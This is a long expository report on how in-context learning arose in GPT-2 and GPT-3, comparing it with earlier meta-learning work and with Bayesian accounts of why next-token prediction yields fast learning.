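# The unplanned emergence of in-context learning, and what it shows about engineered and emergent capabilities

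## What in-context learning is, and four senses in which it was unplanned

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to the model itself. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. By then, researchers in meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn, had spent years trying to design fast learners. GPT-3 was simply trained to predict text, and fast learning emerged as a by-product. Many people have since drawn general lessons from this about whether anyone can forecast what AI systems will be able to do or understand how they learn, and whether the automation of research will be designed or emerge unplanned.

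### From predicting text to picking up a task

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To train it, developers run it over text that people have already written and penalise it at each position according to the probability it gave to the token that really followed. The average penalty is the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

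L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigned. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token to which it gave 1/8 costs three. After each batch of text an optimisation procedure nudges the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network (GPT-3 has 175 billion of them), in whatever direction lowers the loss. This is next-token prediction, and in models like GPT-3 it is the whole of what developers call pre-training. Today's chat models get further training afterwards, much of it on following instructions, but the puzzle about in-context learning already arises with the pre-trained model alone.

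Now suppose someone gives a finished model this input:

```
stone -> tonesu
lamp -> amplu
river -> iverru
cloud ->
```

The rule is to move the first letter to the end and add a "u". A model that has learned the rule will give high probability to the tokens that spell "loudcu". An input like this, with a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, is called a few-shot prompt.

As the model processes the prompt, each layer of its network computes activations, which are temporary numbers that depend on the text. The activations at the last arrow depend on the three solved cases above it, and so does the prediction. The weights don't change, so the rule is lost when a new input replaces the prompt. The usual alternative in 2020 was fine-tuning, in which developers change the model's weights by training it further on one task. Brown and colleagues write that this typically takes thousands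 to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100, because no more would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once.

The model may have learned the word game from the examples or only recognised it, since pig Latin works in much the same way and is common on the internet. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows from training; in task learning, it acquires a new rule from them. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to cover both and left the question open. The explanation in a Stanford AI Lab post is closer to recognition, with the prompt helping the model "locate" a concept it acquired in pre-training. The post treats one case as unsettled, a made-up task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports, which GPT-3 performed almost perfectly although hardly anyone can have written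 such lists before.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a much wider definition, which covers every case in which earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts. More exactly, the best possible predictor that sees the whole history must do better than the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position. The minimal case is a memory task in which the system is shown an item and has to reproduce it after a delay. Working out which noun a pronoun refers to also qualifies. Any competent language model does some in-context learning in this wide sense, and that is not surprising. The surprising ability was the narrower one of picking up a task, and this report uses "in-context learning" in that narrower sense from here on.

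### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-learning has two nested loops. In the outer loop, training slowly changes the weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the trained system adapts quickly to the current task.

In explicit meta-training, researchers set up this structure on purpose. They construct a large set of small tasks, such as telling apart five unfamiliar kinds of object after one picture of each. The system gets the examples for one task and then a new case, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its loss on the new case. Over many tasks, the outer loop favours weights that let the system learn quickly.

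In one branch of this work, which Lampinen and colleagues call memory-based meta-learning, the inner loop takes place entirely in the network's activations, as in the word game. So learning with fixed weights was not new, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out. According to the post, the mystery is that the language model, unlike the meta-learning models, could learn from examples without anyone having trained it to do so.

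Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in terms of meta-learning. Pre-training is the outer loop, and in-context learning is their name for the inner loop, which runs within a single pass over the input. Ordinary text supplies a rough substitute for the tasks constructed for meta-learning, though nobody arranged it for that purpose. For example, a web page may hold a column of sums or a list of phrases with their translations, and a model that works out the pattern early in the list will predict the rest better.

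### Three meanings of "emergent"

Here, an engineered capability is one that the designers aimed at and built the objective, the data or the architecture to produce. An emergent capability arises from training although nobody specified it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) observes that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because such systems "arise by design". It contrasts them with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond. That property was never a target of design, learning or selection. A language model falls between the two cases because its designers did train it toward a target, but that target was prediction rather than in-context learning.

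Writers on AI use "emergent" in at least three ways.

The broadest sense comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report on models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Emergence there means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They describe the history of AI as a series of stages in which more and more emerges. With machine learning, from the 1990s, the way to perform a task emerges from examples, whereas programmers had previously written it out. With deep learning, from about 2010, the features that a system uses for its predictions emerge too. With foundation models, whole functions such as in-context learning emerge. They write that in-context learning was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", which makes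 two claims, one about the training and one about what people expected.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They based this on the idea that quantitative changes in a system can bring about qualitative ones, and took their wording of that idea from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, had argued that the Stanford definition fits self-organising systems better than emergence, and gave melting ice as his own example of emergence as the temperature rises. Wei and colleagues emphasise that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models, and their survey lists dozens of candidates.

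The remaining sense is surprise, and the most careful version of it comes from robotics. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) apply a test with three conditions. First, a designer builds a system by specifying local interactions in one language (neurons, connections, weights). Second, an observer who fully understands the design describes the running system in another language (it recognises handwriting). Third, the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. Because people are easily surprised, the important measure is how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to explain it away. In one of their scenarios, an engineer evolves a robot that clears 72% of the litter from an office floor, as ordered. The engineer expected the robot to work but still cannot explain how it does.

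That scenario separates a failure to predict from a failure to explain, although the word "surprise" usually covers both. The other meanings can also apply separately. Training gives a model its knowledge of common spellings, for example, yet even very small models have it. An ability that appears only in large models stops being unexpected once people have seen it in a few of them. In *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found at least four uses of "emergent" in the research literature. They class one of these, anything the model learned from its pre-training data, as the opposite of another, anything it was not explicitly trained for.

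### Four senses of "unplanned"

"Unplanned" is also ambiguous. Calling in-context learning unplanned may be a claim about the training objective, the architecture, the researchers' intentions or their expectations, and different evidence is relevant to each.

*Not in the training objective.* The formula for the loss rewards only the probability given to the next token and has no term for learning from examples. But the loss is averaged over actual text, so the data are as much a part of the objective as the formula is, and an ability with no term in the formula might still be the best way to lower the loss on that text. Rogers and Luccioni argue that "not explicitly trained for" can mean that the training data held nothing relevant, or only that the developers did not know what the data held. They find no evidence that the first is true of any emergent property, since nobody has a method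 for tracing a model's output back to all the training text that could have supported it. Their example of the second is ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves, which are unsurprising because the web contains many chess transcripts.

In-context learning was not built into GPT-3's architecture. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network in which the computation at each position can draw on all earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. No component is dedicated to storing solved examples and fitting a rule to them. However, an architecture may lack a dedicated part for an ability and still make that ability far easier to acquire than another architecture would.

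In one sense, a capability is unplanned if *the researchers did not intend it*. Whether this is true can differ between models, because it depends on what particular people intended at the time. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test whether in-context learning improves with scale, so it was not a by-product for them, though it may have been for the builders of earlier models.

*Not foreseen.* Foreseeing something is different from intending it. People foresee a drug's side effects without intending them, and they often intend things they aren't confident will happen. "Nobody foresaw it" is also a weaker claim than "nobody could have foreseen it". Letters, papers and forecasts from the time can settle whether anyone foresaw it, but whether anyone could have depends on what could be worked out from the knowledge then available.

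Even in a system that counts as engineered, a capability can be unplanned in some of these senses and not in others. In explicit memory-based meta-training, for example, the researchers want fast learning and the objective rewards it, but the learning procedure ends up in the weights without anyone having written it, as it does in GPT-3.

### The argument from in-context learning

No single work sets out the whole argument that people build on this case, though pieces of it appear in several. Put together, it has six premises:

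1. Researchers in meta-learning tried for years to produce fast, flexible learners by design, with tasks and objectives constructed for the purpose.
2. Fast learning across a wide range of tasks then appeared in language models whose developers had trained them only to predict the next token.
3. In those models the ability was unplanned: it was not in the objective or the architecture, and the researchers neither intended it nor foresaw it.
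4. If a capability is unplanned, the people who train the system cannot forecast it from what they know about the training.
5. If a capability is unplanned, no design exists that would tell those people how it works.
6. In-context learning is a fair sample of how important capabilities arrive, including the capabilities that would let AI systems take over learning and research from people.

Three conclusions are supposed to follow.

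- On forecasting, from premises 3, 4 and 6: nobody can reliably forecast the important capabilities of future models.
- On legibility, from premises 3, 5 and 6: nobody can read how such systems learn, because the method of learning is something that training produced and no person wrote.
- On future automation, from premises 1, 2 and 6: the automation of learning and research will emerge from general training, and efforts to design it directly will lose out.

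The forecasting conclusion has the most explicit support in the literature. Steinhardt inferred from in-context learning and similar cases that "we should expect new behaviors to emerge routinely", some of them quite suddenly. Wei and colleagues add that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that existing models can perform from a few-shot prompt.

The argument about legibility rests mainly on a claim by Bommasani and colleagues that foundation models are hard to understand because their power comes from emergent qualities and not from explicit construction. An imagined case in Ronald and Sipper's *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* illustrates the problem. A neural network that recognises faces scores 98.5% in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at the entrance to city hall. The engineer eventually blames the lighting, but cannot explain the failure in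 terms of neurons and weights, and can only retrain the network on the spot.

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford end their sequence with in-context learning. The conclusion about automation extends it to methods of learning, and then to research itself.

The conclusions also depend on different senses of "unplanned". The one about forecasting depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the ability, regardless of whether anyone wanted it. The one about legibility depends on what people wrote down, which was only the objective and the architecture. The one about automation depends on what people intended, and contrasts the researchers who aimed at fast learning with the developers who got it while training for something else. A discovery that undermines one sense could therefore undermine one conclusion without affecting the other two.

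## The documentary record: what researchers sought, expected and found, 2001 to 2020

The third premise of the argument is partly the historical claim that researchers neither intended nor foresaw in-context learning. Readers can check this against papers and talks from the time, as long as they pay attention to the dates. These sources come from meta-learning researchers, who deliberately built systems that learn quickly, and from a group at OpenAI, which trained larger and larger language models and wrote down what it hoped to see. The OpenAI group had read and cited the meta-learning work.

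### Fast learners built on purpose

Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, dates his first publication on metalearning to his 1987 diploma thesis, and Cotter and Conwell published "Fixed-weight networks can learn" in 1990. Researchers then mostly looked for learning procedures with evolutionary methods, generating many variants, keeping the best and varying those again. This takes so much computation that it worked only for small systems.

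In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) wanted to train much larger meta-learners by gradient descent, which is also used to train language models. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. For each training sequence they picked a function f. At step j the network received a new argument, x(j), and the previous answer, f(x(j−1)), and had to output f(x(j)). They supplied each answer one step late so that the network could not simply copy it. Training penalised every wrong output, including the early ones, so it favoured weights that let the network work out the function from few examples.

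In the hardest test, the functions were quadratics in two variables with six randomly drawn coefficients. After training on 128 of these, a network with 5,373 weights could approximate a new quadratic from about 35 examples. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no step-by-step learning algorithm that did comparably well. They expected the LSTM, a recurrent network with cells that preserve information over many steps, to work because every example carries the same amount of information about the function, whether it comes early or late. A network that gradually loses its early examples is therefore at a disadvantage. The LSTM succeeded on simple logical functions, while the other recurrent networks they tried failed.

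Fifteen years later Santoro and colleagues (2016) gave the network a separate memory. According to *A Systematic Review of Few-Shot Learning in Medical Imaging* (2023), they kept the one-step delay, so the system receives each new input together with the label of the previous one. It stores inputs with their labels and retrieves the label of a familiar input by comparing that input with what is in memory. New entries overwrite either the least recently used slot or the most recently used one, as described in *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017). The system achieved one-shot learning, which uses a single example per class, on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Designers also tried one-shot learning on language, as in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), which includes a task built from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection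 of English text.

MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), works differently, because its inner loop does change the weights. Starting from shared weights θ, the system takes one or a few gradient steps on the handful of examples for task i. With a single step of size α this gives

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that task. The outer loop then adjusts θ so that the losses *after* the step, Lᵢ(θᵢ′), are as low as possible on average. It is looking for a starting point from which a little ordinary training goes a long way.

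Researchers worked on this for years, as the first premise says, but they didn't fail. They built systems that learned quickly, some with fixed weights, but their range was narrow. A network trained on quadratics could learn a new quadratic, and one trained on handwritten characters could learn a new character. Someone had to construct each family of tasks.

### The speculation behind GPT-2

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's GPT-2 team, Radford, Wu and colleagues, complained that AI systems were narrow experts and suspected that training on one task at a time was a major cause. The two most ambitious attempts to train a language system on many tasks had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. In meta-learning terms, each combination is a single training example, and machine-learning systems typically need hundreds to thousands of examples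 to generalise well. The team thought it would be very hard to build that many datasets by hand, so it looked for tasks that people had already written down.

Radford and colleagues reasoned that a system that performs one task estimates p(output | input), while a system that performs many has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence may need translating or summarising. Ordinary language can describe the task, the input and the output in one string of text. If a string consists of the words "translate to french", an English sentence and its French version, then predicting the last part of the string is translating. The loss on the outputs is therefore part of the loss on the whole text, and a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also perform the task as well as possible. Radford and colleagues recognised that real training may never get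 near that optimum. In preliminary experiments on text laid out in this way, large enough models did learn the tasks, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

Text from the web is much messier. For such text, Radford and colleagues offered only a "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks a text demonstrates, because this would help it predict the text.

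They built their training dataset, WebText, from the text of about 8 million web documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts that received some approval from other users. They wanted a large and varied collection so that it would contain demonstrations of tasks in many settings, and they print some that they found, such as French phrases with English translations in brackets.

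The researchers then tested four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, without fine-tuning. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a document, the largest model, GPT-2, scored 55 F1. (F1 measures the overlap between the words of the given answer and those of the correct one, on a scale to 100; people score about 89.) This equalled or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. Some of GPT-2's answers relied on shallow methods, and it often answered a "who" question with any name from the document. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts without supplying a document, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest model did no better than the 1.0% scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

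Radford and colleagues put example pairs in the input for translation and Natural Questions to show the model which task to attempt. These were few-shot prompts a year before GPT-3, although the paper calls all its results "zero-shot", which usually means no examples. Nobody measured how much the examples helped. The research question was whether the model could perform tasks it had never been trained on.

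The GPT-2 team had speculated that the ability to perform tasks would emerge in general, but they were surprised by how well the model translated French into English. It did better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, although the team had filtered non-English pages out of WebText. When they checked, they found that about 10 megabytes of French remained.

The speculation appeared in the same paper as the results that support it, so it can't count as a forecast of GPT-2's abilities. But it was published before GPT-3.

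### Loss by position in the context

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that a language model's loss falls very regularly as the model grows. If N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions, and data and training time are not the limit, then

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the model multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

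That formula averages over all the tokens in an input. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues looked at each position separately, from the first token to the 1,024th. For a model of a given size, the loss falls roughly as a power law in the position, so it drops by about the same proportion from the 10th token to the 20th as from the 100th to the 200th. Hochreiter's group had plotted a similar pattern in 2001, when their network's error fell as it saw more examples of a new function. Larger language models had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to use. Their loss also fell faster over the early tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that larger models need less context to detect a pattern.

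This fits the wide definition of in-context learning, in which any use of earlier text counts. But a falling curve doesn't show that a model can pick up a task. The 500th word of a news article is easier to predict than the fifth for simpler reasons, such as that it's clear by then who the article is about. The curve also depends on how the model was trained. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modest models trained on inputs of only 8 tokens predicted the very first tokens better than their largest models trained on 1,024-token inputs, because the 8-token models could use all their capacity on those tokens.

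They left open whether the power law came from long-range patterns in language or from the architecture and training method. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020) suggests that it came from the data. Loss by position follows a similar law across successive frames of video, but not when a model predicts images pixel by pixel. In images, the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre.

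The date of publication matters more to the question of foresight than these doubts do. About four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues published a measured link between model size and how quickly a model adapts to context, and all ten of them are among that paper's 31 authors.

### The GPT-3 hypothesis and its test

Brown and colleagues introduced their experiment with GPT-2's poor scores, such as 55 F1 on CoQA, which was by then more than 35 points behind the best systems. They concluded that meta-learning in language models needed substantial improvement before anyone could use it. They argued that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and that lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks. They also argued that in-context learning requires a model to absorb many skills into its weights, and that a larger model has more room for them. They therefore thought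 it plausible that "in-context learning abilities might show similarly strong gains with scale", and trained GPT-3 to test this hypothesis.

The GPT-3 researchers trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets under three conditions. The model received only an instruction in the zero-shot condition, an instruction and one solved example in the one-shot condition, and an instruction and as many examples as fit in its context window in the few-shot condition. The researchers usually drew the few-shot examples at random from the dataset's training questions. They chose a model that predicts strictly from left to right because it made in-context learning easier to study, although other research suggested that networks that read text in both directions do better after fine-tuning, and they accepted that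 their model might perform worse as a result. Among earlier meta-learning systems, they considered RL², which learns reinforcement-learning tasks within its activations, the most similar in structure, and they also noted a resemblance to the 2001 network.

The table gives some of the scores that Brown and colleagues reported for the largest model.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
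| TriviaQA (general knowledge), % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a document), F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions, % correct | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions, % correct | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word, % correct | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Spelling a reversed word forwards, % correct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3's score of 71.2% on TriviaQA got much of the attention because it beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer from memory. But it is weak evidence of in-context learning. GPT-3 scored 64.3% without any examples, so the examples added about seven points and the rest came from knowledge in the weights. On CoQA, examples added three and a half points. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 scored 4.1% with examples in its prompt, so the comparable GPT-3 score is 29.9%. The increase reflects both better use of examples and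 a larger store of facts.

The word puzzles are more informative. In one, the model is given a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and has to return "succession". It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% with examples, so most of its success depended on the examples. Brown and colleagues thought the model was learning such tasks from the prompt, because the puzzles were artificial enough to be unlikely in the training text, but they couldn't confirm this. They were sure that the ability to translate, by contrast, came from pre-training. No model of any size could do the puzzle that required reversing the letters of a word.

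As for the hypothesis, average scores over 42 benchmarks rose with model size in all three conditions, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot ones. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, but many of the individual tests show the same pattern. There were clear exceptions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples, no better than chance, and rephrasing the question didn't help. In arithmetic, the gains came late and suddenly. The 13-billion-weight model got about half of the two-digit additions right, and the 175-billion-weight model got all of them right.

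The hypothesis was that in-context learning would improve strongly with size. The predicted direction was correct, but the hypothesis included no figure for any task, and no one could have used it to predict that two-digit addition would work and WiC would not.

### What the authors said afterwards

In an August 2020 talk on the project's origins, the paper's first author described GPT-3 as a test of three predictions: that loss would keep falling with size, that in-context learning would improve with size, and that lower loss would go with better performance on other tasks (Brown, 2020, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*). He traced the second prediction to the scaling-laws work, whose plot of loss by token he called basically the same thing as GPT-3's in-context learning. He recalled that the effect had not really surprised anyone, but that nobody had studied it very carefully either.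 He said the evidence for the three predictions was good enough for OpenAI to pay for another two orders of magnitude in computing power.

Beforehand, he gave perhaps a 60% chance that the loss would stay on the curve, while the physicists behind the scaling laws were more confident that the trend would hold. He gave no estimate for in-context learning.

Brown gave this account after the success, when people tend to remember their expectations as more accurate than they were, but it matches what his colleagues had published. The list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper credits Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains.

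Brown and colleagues struck a different tone in their press statement for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper in December 2020. They wrote that they had set out to make a language model ten times larger than any before it, and that "out of this model emerged a new capability", namely few-shot learning. According to the paper's own contributions list, the capability wasn't new, and according to its introduction, they had built the model to look for it. The press statement alone would give the wrong impression that they had built a big model to see what happened. "Emerged" is still a fair word in the broad sense that nobody had specified the ability, even though they were looking for it. The paper and the January appendix are better evidence of what they expected than a summary for journalists.

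Brown and colleagues also forecast in this statement that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling". Their measurements didn't require that conclusion, since they reported at most a slight departure from the power law. Their reasons were more general. Next-token prediction treats every token as equally important, it trains a model to predict when a useful assistant has to act, and a text-only model lacks any experience of the physical world. They suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers later did all three, so the advice was good. The forecast is hard to score, because they never said what reaching the limit would look like, and later progress came from larger models and new methods together. If they meant that making models larger would bring little further improvement, they were wrong, although they had judged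 the previous step of scaling correctly.

In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak (2023) quotes a press report of a conference at which Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 research, recalled capabilities the team had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. The team learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei was speaking from memory, his remarks were reported by a journalist, and his examples are skills more than ways of learning. His account still fits the French surprise of 2019 and doesn't contradict Brown. The team expected a model that could pick up tasks from its input, but didn't know which tasks those would be.

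### How the case scores on the four senses

*The training objective.* GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both trained on plain next-token prediction, an objective that was not designed to produce in-context learning. Nobody constructed tasks for the training data, but Radford and colleagues collected WebText partly for the task demonstrations it would contain. An enlarged version of WebText made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix.

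GPT-3's architecture was even less planned for in-context learning. Hochreiter's group chose the LSTM based on a theory of learning from examples, and Santoro's group added a memory for that purpose. GPT-3 used GPT-2's transformer with small changes, and the only design choice the GPT-3 paper linked to in-context learning was reading text from left to right, which GPT-2 already did.

Radford and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to infer tasks from text, and the GPT-3 team explicitly sought better in-context learning, so the usual story of an unplanned ability is wrong from 2019 onwards. If there was an accident, it must have happened before 2019, and the evidence from that period is thin. Radford and colleagues name as an inspiration a 2018 system by Liu and colleagues that was trained to generate Wikipedia articles and also learned to translate names between languages. Researchers were noticing side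 effects by then. They may have noticed so few partly because the effects were tiny, since the smallest GPT-2 model, equivalent to OpenAI's first GPT, could hardly answer a factual question.

By 2019 OpenAI researchers had speculated in print that models would infer tasks, and by early 2020 they had measurements suggesting that larger models would do it better. They tested this hypothesis with GPT-3, but did not foresee the particular tasks or the size of the gains. Bommasani and colleagues' statement that in-context learning was not anticipated is therefore too strong for GPT-3, though it may well be true of most researchers outside OpenAI.

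This weakens the third premise and the forecasting conclusion that depends on it, since a capability that a few people predicted in outline is a poor example of one that nobody could predict. The conclusion about automation is also somewhat weaker, because the GPT-2 team had read the meta-learning literature and was aiming for something very similar to fast learning. The main difference was that the team found its tasks in text people had written for other reasons, instead of constructing them by hand as the meta-learning researchers did.

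## What theory says: whether the training objective already implied in-context learning

Researchers at OpenAI hoped that in-context learning would improve with model size, and it did. That result doesn't settle whether anyone could have derived the ability beforehand. If it follows from the training objective and the data, then few people had worked out that consequence, and their surprise is better evidence about them than about language models. Researchers at DeepMind had a very similar surprise a few years earlier, and the dispute about it centered on the same question.

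### A second learning algorithm at DeepMind

In papers of 2016 and 2018, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that bring reward. Matt Botvinick, a co-author and DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, explained the set-up in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A box has two buttons, and each gives out a sweet with its own fixed probability. The network has to find the better button by trying them. It then gets a long series of new boxes, each with new probabilities, while the learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights.

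The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network another box. It tried both buttons and settled on the better one. Since the weights could no longer change, what it learned about this box had to be stored in its activations. Botvinick said the group had started with one learning algorithm, and "another learning algorithm kind of emerges out of thin air". He recalled that this seemed almost magical at first. The frozen network also changed how fast it learned, relying more on recent results when the payoffs kept shifting, as people do.

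Botvinick contrasted this with engineered forms of meta-learning, in which somebody designs the learning algorithm. His group's version needed only a network with memory, reinforcement learning to shape how it used that memory, and a series of related tasks. With those in place, he said, "you can't stop it". He gave Santoro's memory-equipped network of 2016, which he had also worked on, as another instance. But Santoro's group had built that network to learn quickly. Botvinick meant that nobody had written its inner learning procedure, which is equally true of Hochreiter's network of 2001.

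Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion that none of this should surprise anyone who knows the basic theory of reinforcement learning. The problem is partially observed, meaning that the system can't see everything that matters, in this case the payoff probabilities. The best next action therefore depends on what has happened so far, and the best policy for a new box has to try the buttons and keep track of the results. In Shah's view, people call this a learning algorithm mainly because researchers have long studied such button problems and used that name for the procedures that solve them. He didn't object to the name and agreed that the learning takes place in the activations, but he didn't think it should be treated as a discovery.

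One commenter replied that most of Botvinick's co-authors had published on machine learning before, so they probably knew the basic theory. Another agreed with Shah that the result was predictable, and said it therefore revealed nothing about the network's internal structure. This commenter argued that a crude rule, such as usually pressing whichever button has been rewarded most lately, would also look like learning to an outside observer. Someone else answered that the crude rule is not the best one, and pointed to evidence that such networks track the quantities a good statistician would need.

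Shah seems to be right about the best policy. But a trained network may not learn it, and the theory of partially observed problems does not cover what training will find. Botvinick's "you can't stop it" is a claim about training, so it goes further than the theory Shah cited. Someone could know that theory well and still be surprised that an ordinary network learned such a policy through ordinary training.

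### Two coins

Predicting text is also a partially observed problem, because a document rarely states what its author is doing, and a reader has to infer it from the words so far. The simplest example uses two coins.

Suppose each training document records the flips of a single coin, and for each document the coin is picked at random from two. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1, and the documents don't label the coin. What is the lowest loss a next-token predictor can achieve?

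On the first flip, the two coins balance out. The probability of heads is 0.5, and the loss is 1.000 bit.

Suppose the first flip is heads. Bayes's rule updates the probability of each coin according to how well it predicted that flip:

P(A | heads) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The probability that the second flip is also heads is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected loss is

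−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.680 bits

By symmetry, the loss is the same if the first flip is tails.

The expected loss on the third flip depends on whether the first two match, which they do with probability 0.82. After two heads, the probability of coin A is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, the probability of another head is 0.890, and the expected loss is 0.499 bits. If the first two flips differ, the evidence cancels out and the expected loss is back to 1 bit. The average loss on the third flip is therefore 0.82 × 0.499 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.589 bits. As the flips continue, the average tends to 0.469 bits, which is the expected loss for someone who knows which coin it is.

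A model that ignores the earlier flips can't get its average loss below 1 bit per flip, so a model that gets close to the minimum must be inferring the coin from the document, with its weights fixed. It does this even though nobody constructed tasks or asked for a fast learner. Each head multiplies the odds of coin A by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the model only has to track the number of heads minus the number of tails.

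### The general result and its conditions

Ortega, Wang, Botvinick and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out the general version of this calculation for memory-based meta-learning. The first version of the report dates from May 2019, a year before GPT-3.

In their set-up, each training sequence has a hidden source θ, such as a coin's bias. Training picks a source with probability P(θ) and then generates a sequence from it. A network with memory reads the sequence item by item and predicts each next item, with the same logarithmic loss that language models have. It never sees θ. Ortega and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is

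π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | θ, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The Bayesian prediction is an average of the predictions from every possible source, weighted by each source's probability given the sequence so far. A network can learn to make the same predictions without anyone programming Bayes's rule into it, because the training sequences already occur in the proportions that the rule implies, and the network only has to match them. Ortega and colleagues call the Bayesian calculation "amortized", meaning that training performs it once and stores the result in the weights.

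Ortega and colleagues tried this with a network of 20 LSTM cells and coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), so after seven heads in eight flips it gives 0.8. The predictor needs only these two counts. When they plotted the trained network's memory states in two dimensions, they found a grid very similar to the one the counts would form.

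This example also makes task recognition harder to distinguish from task learning. The same formula applies whether the predictor has to recognise which of two known coins it has or estimate a bias from a continuous range, where the exact value may never have appeared in training.

In the Bayesian account, the ideal predictor loses at most −log₂ P(θ) more bits in total than a predictor that knows the source in advance, however long the sequence is. This limit is 1 bit for the two coins and about 20 bits for a task that accounts for one training document in a million. A solved example supplies about ten of those bits if its answer follows from the task and would otherwise have had a probability of one in a thousand. An ideal predictor could therefore identify even a very rare task from two or three such examples, which makes it less surprising that short prompts worked for GPT-3.

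The result holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and has enough memory for the relevant facts about the past, and if training uses enough sequences and reaches the minimum. Ortega and colleagues call this last condition "a very strong assumption" and say that whether it holds depends partly on the network's architecture, the optimisation method and the complexity of the tasks. They also note that the network's behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training, including longer sequences, depends on how it generalises.

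A short passage on "spontaneous" meta-learning comes closer to the case of language models, because it involves no constructed tasks. A predictor with a finite number of memory states reads one endless stream of data, so it must return to at least one of those states again and again. Cutting the stream at each return gives pieces that all begin with the predictor in the same state, though the state of the process generating the data may differ from piece to piece. Meta-training is similar, with a fresh learner and a new hidden source each time. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training on a long enough stretch of the stream amounts to meta-learning, and they warn that the designer can't easily control what the system learns to learn.

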